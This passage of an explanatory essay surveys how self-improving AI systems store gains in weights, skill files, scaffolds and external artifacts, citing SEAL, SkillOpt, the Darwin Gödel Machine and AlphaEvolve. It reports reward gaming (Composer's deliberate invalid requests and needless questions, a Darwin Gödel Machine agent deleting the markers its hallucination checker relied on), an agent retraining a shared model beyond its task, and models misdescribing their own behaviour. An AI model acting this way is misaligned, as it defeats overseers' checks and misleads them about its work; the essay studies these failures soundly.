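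SEAL runs one loop inside another. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes a list of its implications, called a self-edit. The optimiser fine-tunes the model on the passage and the self-edit, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The outer loop uses the answers to score the self-edit. In each round, the model writes five self-edits for each of 50 passages. Zweiger and colleagues keep the highest-scoring one for each passage and fine-tune the original model on those 50 self-edits, so that it gets better at writing them.

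The inner loop stores the facts of one passage in the weights, but during this training the updated versions of the model serve only to produce a score. The outer loop stores a skill at preparing study material, which remains in the main model. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, also distinguishes adding a passage's information to the weights from improving the ability to do so.

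After two rounds, Zweiger and colleagues tested a 7-billion-weight model on new passages. The table gives the percentage of questions it answered correctly without seeing the text:

| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before outer-loop training | 39.7 | 41.0 |
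| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, after outer-loop training (SEAL) | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone barely helped. The model needed training on the same facts in several forms. After the outer loop, training on its own notes worked slightly better than training on notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model.

However, a better instruction would have achieved the whole of the headline gain without outer-loop training. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the original model to rewrite each passage in a few different ways, instead of listing implications, it reached 49.4%. Outer-loop training then raised this to 55.6%, so it does seem to help.

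Their other experiment used visual puzzles from a benchmark called ARC. Each self-edit specified how to vary the example puzzles, for instance by rotating them, and set options such as the step size. After outer-loop training, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct answer, compared with 20% before it. The model solved none of the puzzles without changing its weights. But Zweiger and colleagues used only eight test puzzles, with five self-edits each, and had picked ones that the model could solve with good settings. The experiment shows that a model can learn to find those settings, but it is little evidence of how SEAL would do on ARC as a whole.

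In these tests, the model started from the same checkpoint for each passage or puzzle, but a system that keeps learning has to apply each update on top of the last. When Zweiger and colleagues did this with a series of passages, accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting, though the model did not collapse completely. SEAL included nothing to prevent forgetting, so other methods may do better.

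### Editing weights without an optimiser

SEAL still relies on the optimiser to turn text into new weights. In November 2026, two papers described models that edit their weights directly. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights through the programming language Python. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session to test its changes. One of its tools replaced a matrix W, a rectangular table of weights, with:

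W − αuuᵀW

Here u is a direction in the model's internal signals, and α is the fraction by which the edit reduces W's output in that direction.

The best edit raised accuracy on 490 new maths problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. The model may not have learned any mathematics, because it was instructed to reduce the number of answers lost to failures such as endless repetition. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space, whereas the edited model finished its answer. The model withdrew its edit in five of the first eight sessions, and every session began from the original weights, so the edits did not build on one another. Smaller models did worse, and one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

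In *Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026), each edited model wrote the next edit. Over five generations, accuracy rose from 73.95% to 76.45% on the problems used to choose among edits, and from 76.30% to 77.75% on separate test problems. The gain on the test problems is the better guide, because choosing edits by their score on a set of problems tends to inflate the score on that set.

*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) applies the idea to agents that act in an environment and describes each update as an explicit edit that can be "read, tested and taken back". An overseer can read the formula for such an edit, but it is harder to work out all of its effects on the model's behaviour.

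### Why a gain in the weights affects other behaviour

An ordinary training step adjusts a huge number of weights by tiny amounts, and the new behaviour comes from the combined effect of these changes. No single weight contains the rule "run suspicious tests alone". Overseers can compare two checkpoints to find out what training changed, which is called model diffing, but they start with billions of small differences.

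A gain stored in the weights also doesn't have to be looked up, as a skill file does, because the model uses its weights every time it produces a word. In SEAL's question test, for example, the model learned to answer without seeing a passage it would earlier have needed. Training a model to do without a text or tool it used to rely on is called internalisation.

The model uses many of the same weights for unrelated tasks. The gradient is computed only from the current batch, so a step that improves flaky-test repairs can damage some other skill without raising the loss on that batch. Developers can add examples of other tasks to the batch, but they can't include every behaviour they want to preserve.

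Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one matrix with random noise, after which the model could solve almost no maths problems. It also failed at image tasks, and its accuracy at finding items on a screen fell from 93% to zero. The undamaged model then worked out a repair using only written maths problems, which restored accuracy on the screen task to 89%. The noise was 200 times as large as the normal variation in the matrix, so an ordinary update would do far less harm. But the experiment shows that maths and image tasks depended on the same small set of weights. Sharing weights also means that learning one task can improve performance on others.

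### Full updates and adapters

Cursor's method changes all of Composer's weights, so each update produces a complete new checkpoint. Developers can instead freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called an adapter. The most common type is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which replaces a matrix W with:

W′ = W + sBA

B and A are narrow matrices whose product has the same shape as W, and s is a fixed scaling factor. Training changes only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 32, which SEAL used for its passages, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. Together they contain about 262,000 numbers, or 1.6% as many as W.

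A developer can keep the adapter in a separate file and load it only when needed. Several adapters can also share one model. Yoshiyama and colleagues use one adapter for the proposer and another for the solver, attached to the same frozen 8-billion-weight model. When they tried a single adapter for both roles, the two sets of updates conflicted.

A separate file makes the change easier to locate, but its contents are still numbers that nobody can simply read. Once loaded, an adapter is part of the model's calculations on every task and can have side effects, just as a full update can. SEAL used adapters, and its model still forgot earlier passages. A developer can also add BA permanently to W, which makes the separate file unnecessary. Zhang and Li do this with their low-rank edits, so each generation starts from the changed model.

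### Access, computing power and a trustworthy score

Changing a model's weights requires access to them. A company that doesn't train its own model from scratch can start from one with public weights. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Access can also lead to training that nobody planned. In Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent assigned a routine repair retrained and replaced a shared model, which changed every service that used it.

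The amount of computation needed for training depends largely on how much it takes to score an attempt. Checking a maths answer takes a fraction of a second. SEAL fine-tunes and tests a model for every score, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of 750 trials takes about six hours on two high-end chips, even though the model is small. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) considers proposals for improving model development itself, where measuring the effect of a single proposal requires a full training run. Its method therefore relies mostly on predicted gains and checks them with a small number of real runs. After training, a gain stored in the main weights requires no extra computation per answer.

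Computing power can't make up for a bad score. SEAL's outer loop needs reference questions for every passage, which most texts don't have. AppWorld's data took five months of human effort. Explorer-Zero avoids much of this work, but only because software can compare the final state of a simulated app with the state the proposer reached.

Even a large company with live users can reward the wrong behavior. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool. Composer learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a penalty. At another point, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

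Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live use because real users notice when the model fails to help them. This is plausible for broken requests and needless questions, but a user whose flaky test finally passes may be satisfied even if the model loosened the test to make it pass.

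## How does a system store a gain outside its weights?

A system can also store a gain in its prompts, its scaffold or an external artifact. This requires no access to the weights, so it also works for a developer who rents a model from another company.

The method of improvement has to be different, however. An optimiser can calculate how the loss would respond to a slight change in any weight, but nobody can change a word or a line of code slightly. The system has to make a whole edit, see what happens and then decide whether to keep it. Zhou and colleagues describe one round of this process with three functions, which in simplified form give:

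Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

P proposes a changed version of the system A. F collects feedback on the proposal, such as test results. R selects what goes into the next round. The *evolver* is the model or procedure that turns records of past work into proposals. It may be the same model that does the work or a stronger one.

### Prompts: editing a skill file with SkillOpt

In *SKILLOPT*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) present a method that improves one skill file while the agent's model and software stay fixed. They divide the tasks into three sets: training tasks on which the agent gains experience, selection tasks for choosing which edits to keep, and test tasks for measuring the final result.

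In each round, the agent attempts 40 training tasks with the current skill file. The scaffold records the agent's messages, commands, outputs and final answers, and its score on each task. The evolver reads these records in groups of eight, with failures separate from successes. A group of failures may show that the agent keeps searching the wrong source or writing its answers in the wrong format, whereas a single failure tends to suggest a rule about that task only. The evolver uses the failures to propose new or corrected rules and the successes to work out which behaviour to preserve.

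The evolver can add, delete or replace passages of the skill file. It merges its proposals, ranks them by expected usefulness, and applies only the top four per round at first and the top two by the end. Yang and colleagues compare this limit to the step size in training a model's weights. An evolver that rewrote the whole file each time could erase rules that already worked.

The agent then attempts the selection tasks with the edited file. The system accepts the edits only if the average score is strictly higher than before. It saves rejected edits and their drops in score in a list, which the evolver reads before proposing more edits.

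After each full pass through the training tasks, the agent repeats 20 of them with both the old and the new skill file. The evolver compares the results and writes longer-term advice into a protected part of the file. This advice has to pass the selection test too. The evolver also keeps notes on which kinds of edit have helped. The agent never sees these notes, and the file that a user receives doesn't include them.

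The table shows GPT-5.5's test scores, in percent, with no skill file and with three kinds of skill file. For the second column, GPT-5.5 wrote a file from a description of the task and never revised it.

| Benchmark | No file | Written once by GPT-5.5 | Written by an expert | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA (factual questions) | 77.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 | 87.3 |
| SpreadsheetBench (spreadsheet tasks) | 41.8 | 43.2 | 72.9 | 80.7 |
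| OfficeQA (questions about office documents) | 33.1 | 51.7 | 66.9 | 72.1 |
| DocVQA (questions about document images) | 78.8 | 89.6 | 90.1 | 91.2 |
| LiveMathematicianBench (mathematics) | 37.6 | 40.0 | 38.4 | 66.9 |
| ALFWorld (simulated household) | 83.6 | 93.3 | 91.8 | 95.5 |
| Average | 58.8 | 66.5 | 73.7 | 82.3 |

SkillOpt raised the average by 23.5 points. The expert's files produced almost two-thirds of that gain without any loop, so much of it comes from simply having good written instructions. The exception is mathematics, where the expert's file barely helped and SkillOpt added 29 points.

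SkillOpt's headline scores are probably a little high, because on SearchQA, SpreadsheetBench and LiveMathematicianBench they match the best results from Yang and colleagues' trials of different edit limits and schedules. With the default settings, SkillOpt scored 77.5% on SpreadsheetBench and 61.3% on LiveMathematicianBench, which are still large improvements.

Very few updates passed the selection test. The six finished files contain one to four accepted updates each and are 379 to 1,995 tokens long, so a person can read any of them in minutes. OfficeQA's 39-point gain came from a single accepted update, but an update can combine several edits, and this one lengthened the file from 145 to 883 tokens. It took between 21 and 214 million tokens to produce each file, but afterwards the agent only has to read it.

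GPT-5.5 was both the agent and the evolver in these runs, so no stronger model was teaching it. Smaller models did best with GPT-5.5 as their evolver. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano still kept 56% to 74% of the gain when they edited their own files, so most of the benefit did not depend on a stronger teacher.

The finished files mostly contain working procedures. For spreadsheets, one rule is to inspect the workbook's structure first and then fill the whole requested range with calculated values instead of formulas, even when the task mentions formulas. SkillOpt learned to require values because the benchmark's grader reads the values in the cells. A user who wanted the totals to update when the data changed would be worse off with the optimized agent. The selection test could not catch this weakness of the method because it used the same grader.

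Other methods edit different kinds of lasting text. Zhou and colleagues describe GEPA, which revises an agent's standing instructions after reviewing records of its work, and ACON, which improves the guidelines for shortening a long history. ACON identifies what the shortening lost by comparing runs that succeeded with the full history to runs that failed with a shortened one. ReasoningBank extracts strategies from successful and failed attempts and stores them as memories while the agent is in use, so later tasks can benefit immediately. But a model classifies the attempts as successes or failures. If it classifies a loosened test as a repaired one, the agent may save loosening tests as a good strategy.

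### Scaffold: the Darwin Gödel Machine

Some early language-model agents saved or improved code. Voyager (2023), an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, kept a library of small programs that had worked and reused them in later tasks. STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, started with a short program that asks a language model to improve other programs, then applied that program to its own code. The models' weights stayed fixed in both systems.

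*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied the idea to a complete coding agent. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each new version instead. It also keeps many variants, an idea borrowed from evolution. Editing an agent's program is itself a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself.

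The first agent was deliberately simple. It was a fixed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Zhang and colleagues put this agent in an archive and ran 80 rounds of four steps each.

**Choosing a parent.** The system picks an agent from the archive at random, but with unequal chances. Each agent i gets a weight:

wᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(αᵢ − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + nᵢ)

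Here α is the share of tasks the agent solves, and n is the number of working offspring it has. An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all agents' weights. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring gets a weight of 0.5. After four working offspring, its weight falls to 0.1. An agent that solves only 20% of its tasks and has no offspring gets about 0.05, so the system will sometimes try to build on a weak agent.

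A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed, then proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a software engineer. The parent edits its own code to carry out the request, which produces a new agent, while the parent stays in the archive.

**Testing.** The new agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts more. The most promising agents attempt 200 tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems.

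**Admission.** The new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. SkillOpt would reject a lower-scoring version. On SWE-bench, about half the new agents met the archive's standard. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, so a stricter rule could have prevented the best agent from being created.

The share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. Zhang and colleagues also ran the system on Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, using a different model for the tasks. They compared the full system with three restricted versions:

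| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any edits | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The first agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always edits the highest-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Keeping only the latest agent removed nearly all of the gain, because one bad edit then hampered every later one. The third row tests self-improvement in the stronger sense. When the first agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, and letting the improved agents do the editing added 11 more. This suggests that better agents make better edits, but some of the difference may come from extra computing, since a full run cost about $22,000, compared with about $10,000 when the first agent made every edit.

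The scores also need some correction for selection, because the system picks its best agent by its results on a limited set of tasks, and luck may account for part of that agent's score. The best agent solved 38% of the 50 Polyglot tasks but 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the first agent's score hardly changed, at 14.2%. The gain on the full benchmark was therefore 16.5 points, about a third smaller than on the 50 tasks. o1 also had the benchmark's hidden tests when it diagnosed failures, but Zhang and colleagues looked through the agents' code and found no solutions copied from them. More convincingly, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, almost as much as the one that evolved on Polyglot. The improvements also carried over to other models.

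The system stored mostly ordinary software engineering improvements. The new agents could view selected lines of a file and replace a single passage, whereas the first agent had to overwrite the whole file. They also made several attempts at a problem, used a model to choose the best, and took earlier attempts into account when making new ones. These agents cost more to run than the first one. Part of the gain is therefore a stored routine for doing more work on every task, although some expensive agents did worse than cheaper ones.

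### An agent that raised its score without doing the work

Zhang and colleagues also applied the Darwin Gödel Machine to a fault in the underlying model. In very long sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote a command and its supposed result as plain text without running the command. For example, it might write that all the tests had passed when it had not run them.

To measure imitation of tool output, the scaffold added special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. If the markers also appeared in text the model had written itself, the model had imitated a tool's output. The agents could not see the checking program and were instructed not to change the markers.

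One agent reached the maximum score of 2.0 after two edits in its line of descent. It had removed the code that added the markers, so the checker had nothing to find, but the model could still invent results. Another agent took more edits, first improving the records and then deleting invented results from the text. It scored 1.67 without interfering with the check.

This is the same problem as the loosened flaky test and Composer's deliberate invalid requests, but here the agent stored the trick in its own program, where it would apply to every later task and be inherited by the agent's descendants. Agents found such shortcuts more often when they could read the checking program, so hiding it helped. But hiding it did not stop the agent from disabling the measurement, because the agent could edit the code that produced the evidence.

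The agents could not modify the program that chose parents and managed the archive. Newer systems relax some of these limits. According to Zhou and colleagues, Hyperagents lets the system modify the agent that proposes improvements as well as the one that does the tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine compares how agents from two lineages handled the same task and uses the comparison to guide changes. RRSI can change prompts, memories, skill files and code together, so a single update can span several locations.

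### Does the system learn, or does it keep its luckiest attempt?

A loop that proposes changes, tests them and keeps the best can raise a score without learning anything from its records. Even keeping the best of fifty random changes would probably raise the score. To find out how much the records help, researchers have to compare the loop with repeated attempts that ignore the records.

*Compile Once, Run Cheap* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with programs for a simulated two-armed robot. A coding agent, usually Claude Code, wrote a program for a task such as moving objects on a cluttered table, tried it out and revised it based on the results. The researchers then froze the program and tested it on new arrangements of the table. It had to succeed at least 95% of the time with no safety stops.

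The agent produced seven passing programs for four of the seven tasks. Five of them passed as first drafts. On the remaining three tasks, all 18 series of attempts failed. On the hardest one, the programs succeeded in 78 to 95 of 100 trials but triggered 3 to 16 safety stops.

In eight controlled comparisons by Bai and colleagues, an agent that started from the previous version of a program and its test records always produced a better program than an agent that started again from nothing. But when the first agent was compared with the best of a matching number of fresh attempts, it won only five times and lost three. So luck and picking the best attempt explain a good part of what looks like learning.

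Some agents also received the previous program without the official test results, though they could still do practice runs. These agents kept most of the advantage. The result is tentative because there were only three such comparisons, but it suggests that the saved program helped the next version more than the feedback on its failures did. This would also help explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine performed so badly without its archive.

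The finished robot programs ran without a language model and succeeded on 148 of 150 new arrangements, so the gain no longer depended on the agent that produced it.

### External artifacts: AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

A system can produce an external artifact that improves later models while the system itself stays unchanged. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models and searches for better algorithms. Google has used the agent to produce such artifacts.

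*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how AlphaEvolve works. A programmer supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is software that scores programs. AlphaEvolve takes earlier programs from a database and uses language models to modify them. It compiles and scores the results, and returns only the highest-ranking correct programs to the database. It also keeps some variety among the programs, for example in length and complexity, so that the search does not settle on one approach too early. Google DeepMind uses a fast model, Gemini Flash, to produce many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, to produce fewer but better ones.

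AlphaEvolve uses a loop similar to the Darwin Gödel Machine's, but its database contains versions of some other program, such as a routine for training neural networks. AlphaEvolve's own weights, prompts and scaffold need not change.

Google DeepMind reported several results from its own operations in May 2025:

- AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which make up much of the work of training a neural network. This made an important routine in Gemini's training 23% faster and cut the total training time by 1%.
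- A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. It had been in use for more than a year.
- AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google included the change in an upcoming version of its AI chip after checking that the circuit still worked correctly.

The first result shows how a large improvement in one component becomes a small one overall. If a routine takes up a fraction f of the training time and becomes s times as fast, the time saved is:

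saving = f × (1 − 1/s)

With s = 1.23 and a saving of 1%, f is about 5%, so even making this routine infinitely fast would have cut training time by only about 5%. Larger savings require improving many components. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve reduces the work on each such routine from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments.

Google can turn a shorter training run into a capability gain by using the spare computing power for more training or experiments, but the shorter run alone does not make Gemini more capable. Google also trains the models that AlphaEvolve runs on, so later versions of AlphaEvolve can get some of the benefit. This loop depends on Google's staff, who choose the problems, approve the code and decide how to use the spare computing power.

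A dataset can have a more direct effect. In the SEAL experiments, a small model improved after training on notes written by GPT-4.1. Those notes are an external artifact. GPT-4.1 did not change when it wrote them, and anyone with a copy could train another model on them. If a developer saves a coding agent's successful sessions, those can also be used to train a model.

Research findings can also improve later models. Sakana AI's *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of DiscoPOP, a training method that a language model discovered and wrote as code over many generations of proposals. DiscoPOP trains a model to favour the better of two answers. Other developers can use a published method like this to train their models without running the system that discovered it.

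### Why faster coding speeds up research only so far

AlphaEvolve works on problems that people choose and software can score. AI companies now also use models for much of their everyday programming, which adds to the code that goes into the next model. Claude, for example, writes most of Anthropic's code.

However, the volume of code is a poor measure of progress. A model can write longer programs than a person would for the same task, and a company's code includes its products as well as its training software.

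AI can do a large share of the work without causing a large speed-up, because the rest of the work still takes as long as before. For the same reason, a 23% faster routine saved only 1% of Gemini's training time. Suppose writing code takes up 40% of a research project and AI reduces that time to nothing. Waiting for experiments, deciding what to try and checking the results still take up the other 60%, so the project goes at most about 1.7 times as fast.

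## Does the tacit and codified distinction fit AI systems?

The obvious way to apply the distinction is to call a gain in the weights tacit and a gain in prompts, scaffold or external artifacts codified. People who build agents already talk this way. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) uses Polanyi and Nonaka to explain why coding agents struggle inside companies. The models were trained mostly on public code and learned its conventions, but a company's own conventions are partly unwritten habits. Bakal proposes writing them down as skill files. Yahoo introduced 87 such files, and the 67 engineers who answered a survey estimated that the files saved them an average of 2.6 hours a week. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes skill files as a way to turn implicit know-how into explicit guidance.

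The tacit and codified distinction fits AI systems in that models are poor at describing what their weights do. It is a much less reliable guide to copying, and to who can understand a gain once someone has written it down.

### Performing without explaining

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two combine to give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in school, which involves carrying the one. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from text that people wrote, but had to find its own way of doing it.

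Claude's case looks like that of Polanyi's cyclist, who follows a rule without being able to state it. But most cyclists know they can't state the rule, while Claude gives a fluent, wrong account of it. This is worse for an overseer, who may believe the account.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested self-knowledge on a larger scale. They measured how 12 models behaved on nine sets of tests, such as how often a model gave up a correct answer when the user objected, and then asked each model to predict its own results. When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions barely correlated with their actual behaviour (0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when they could see the exact test questions, but it was 0.28 when they answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general". The predictions seem to reflect roughly how AI assistants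 behave, and little about the particular model. The models also described their own harmful behaviour more favourably than that of a generic agent.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports some evidence on the other side, from a different experiment. An observer sees a model's answer to one question and has to predict its answer to a similar one. The observer predicts better after reading the model's explanation. The two results are compatible, since an explanation can help predict answers to similar questions even if it gets the mechanism wrong. For example, someone who wrongly believes that Claude adds by carrying the one will still predict most of its sums correctly.

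*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports that models can learn to describe their internal procedures accurately, though it warns that high-stakes uses need an independent check. Some of a model's knowledge may therefore seem tacit only because the model has not yet been trained to describe it.

### Davies's three conditions

A model's failure to explain itself doesn't show that it has any knowledge to explain. A thermostat can't explain itself either. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can hold tacit knowledge in a sense that the philosopher Martin Davies defined in 1990. Davies wanted something between a rule that a programmer can read in a system's code and behaviour that merely happens to fit a rule. He set three conditions:

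- *Semantic description.* The system's inputs and outputs have to mean something. Sentences clearly do.
- *Causal systematicity.* When several inputs and outputs follow a common pattern, one internal mechanism has to be responsible for all of them. A network that has memorised a hundred sentences about the Eiffel Tower separately would fail this condition, even if it always answered "Paris".
- *Syntactic structure.* Inputs with a common meaning need a common physical property that sends them to that mechanism.

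Davies thought that neural networks fail the third condition. A network represents "coffee" a little differently in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so there is no single property that both inputs share. Budding replies that the property need not be identical in both inputs. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, and words with similar meanings get similar lists. If similar lists lead to the same processing, they serve the same purpose as Davies's shared property.

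Experiments are needed to determine whether they lead to the same processing. Budding relies on work by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The model then also mentioned passing the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. If it had memorised each sentence separately, the edit should have changed only one answer.

Budding calls this evidence preliminary, and it concerns facts, whereas a procedure such as isolating a flaky test might depend on many mechanisms. Researchers could test this in the same way, by editing the weights and checking whether the model stops following the procedure in every programming language or only in one.

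Tacit knowledge in Davies's sense is also less mysterious than in Polanyi's, because an observer with the right tools might find the mechanism and state the rule. Budding distinguishes this from a case where nobody could describe the mechanism even in principle. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) defends the stronger view that tacit knowledge is impossible to write down, not just too long to write down. If so, better tools will never make the most valuable gains readable. But as with the human skills that Cowan discussed, nobody can tell from a failed attempt to describe a gain whether the description is impossible or only too expensive.

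### Hard to read but easy to copy

In people, tacit knowledge is both hard to read and slow to pass on, which is why the Matsushita developer had to train with the baker. Much of the management research depends on these two properties occurring together.

Unlike tacit knowledge in people, the skills stored in a model's weights are easy to copy, even though the weights are unreadable. A checkpoint is a file, and anyone with access can copy it exactly without understanding it. The copy has every skill of the original, including those that nobody has noticed. Szulanski's main barriers to transfer, a recipient who can't absorb the practice and people who don't know why it works, don't impede copying. Security keeps a company's weights from its competitors, and if it fails, the weights' unreadability offers no further protection.

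The difficulty of transferring tacit knowledge returns when someone wants to move a single gain to a different model. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) points out that an adapter works only with the model it was trained for, whereas a skill file is portable text.

However, as Polanyi would expect, a reader needs background knowledge to use a text. Bakal's agents can follow a short instruction about public code because their training supplies the codebook needed to interpret it, but they may not understand an equally short instruction about a company's private systems. Even good notes can lower a model's performance. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, found that smaller models performed worse when they read notes from a larger model.

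Code causes a different problem for the mapping. It is fully codified, since a computer can run it without further explanation, but perhaps nobody understands it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes developers who accept working code from agents before they can explain it, and calls this comprehension debt. One developer said that when a bug appears, "people cannot understand the code, so we let AI inspect it", after which the team runs its tests and continues working.

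Old software has always had this problem, but *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) argues that AI makes it worse. People form some idea of how code works when they write it, even if it is messy, but they can accept generated code without doing so. Cowan's economics professor could still open the textbook, but with generated code there may never have been a codebook in anyone's head. The size of the problem is unclear because much of the evidence is self-reported by developers. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how well people understand particular pieces of software.

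Some gains are stored outside the model but are still unreadable. A soft prompt, for example, is a series of number lists that a developer trains and feeds to the model in place of words. Replacing each list with the nearest real word can produce a misleading text. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) tested more than 60 chosen sentences, some of them instructions for unrelated tasks, and found soft prompts that performed the intended task well while their nearest words spelled out the chosen sentence. A harmful soft prompt could therefore look like a harmless instruction.

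*Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) presents a better method of reading soft prompts, in which the model itself describes the prompt in words while processing it. The descriptions were often accurate, especially for prompts that worked well, and some revealed biases that also appeared in the model's answers.

Readable text can even be stored in unreadable form. *LatentSkill* (2026) presents a program that converts a skill file into an adapter, which the model loads instead of the text.

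It makes more sense to rate each location on two separate scales:

| Location | Can people read it? | Is it easy to copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, except partly and with special tools | Yes, as a whole checkpoint. One gain is hard to separate and move to a different model |
| Prompts | Yes, if they are text. Soft prompts need special tools | Yes, but text helps only a model that can use it, and a soft prompt depends on its model |
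| Scaffold | Yes, line by line. People may not understand how the whole works | Yes, together with the software and tools it needs |
| External artifacts | It depends. A short method is readable, while a large dataset is readable only in samples | Usually yes, for anyone with access |

Human tacit knowledge would get "no" on both scales, but none of the locations in the table does. Weights get "no" only on the first scale, so an overseer who calls them "tacit" should not assume that the second "no" also applies.

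### Writing a habit down

Nonaka's four conversions are more useful than his two categories, because gains in AI systems often move from one location to another. *Combination* is the simplest case, as when an evolver merges several skill files. *Socialisation* resembles distillation, in which one model trains on another's outputs and picks up habits that nobody has stated. The comparison is loose, because the student model learns from thousands of examples rather than from shared experience.

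*Externalisation* happens when a model turns what it does into text, as SkillOpt's evolver does with records of an agent's work. Zhou, Chai and colleagues use the word more broadly, for moving any burden from the model to its surroundings. They cite the psychologist Donald Norman's example of a shopping list, which doesn't improve anyone's memory but replaces remembering with the easier task of reading. Similarly, a skill file may improve a system's work without faithfully copying anything in the weights.

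A different model may be better at writing such a file than the model that has the skill. When Blandfort and Pawar gave a model a record of its own past behaviour, its predictions of its further behaviour correlated with the results at 0.19. Another model given the same record reached 0.28.

*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from human experts, in a study of how maths tutors respond to children's mistakes. Other researchers had already interviewed four expert tutors and turned their accounts into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues gave GPT-4o a set of 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to write down how the experts think.

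They then tested the guides in two experiments. In the first, GPT-4o replied to new mistakes using each guide. In the second, novices who had never tutored maths did the same, with about 90 people per group. GPT-4o scored all replies from 0 to 10. The model's replies scored 0.25 points higher with its own guide than with the guide from the expert interviews. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. GPT-4o's guide closed this gap, and novices who used it scored 0.52 points higher than those who used the experts' guide.

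The examples were essential. When GPT-4o wrote a guide without seeing any conversations, its guide was no better than the one from the interviews. This supports the idea that the model found something in the experts' behaviour that the experts had not put into words.

The title claims more than the experiments show, though. With GPT-4o's guide, the model's replies scored 0.68 points higher than the experts' own replies. A faithful account of how experts work should reproduce their results, so this guide probably contains something other than their knowledge, most likely an emphasis on warmth. Two of its steps tell the tutor to acknowledge the child's effort and to end with encouragement. Among the novices, replies written with this guide were clearly more caring than those written with the experts' guide, but did not differ significantly in usefulness. GPT-4o also did most of the scoring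 and may favor replies that follow its own advice, although Cho and colleagues had experienced tutors rate 40 of the conversations to check the scoring criteria.

The study is still reasonable evidence that an observer can state some of what a skilled person knows only tacitly. So both "tacit" and "codified" have to be defined relative to someone.

*From LoRA to Language* tests whether a gain stored in an adapter can also be put into words, by trying to recover the skill file from the adapter's weights. This works well if the adapter learned to reproduce the file's text, but poorly if it trained only on answers the file had influenced, because it never learned the text itself. In that case, an agent can run the model with and without the adapter on real tasks and write a new skill file from the differences, which is close to what Cho and colleagues did with novices and experts.

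### Training a model until the text is unnecessary

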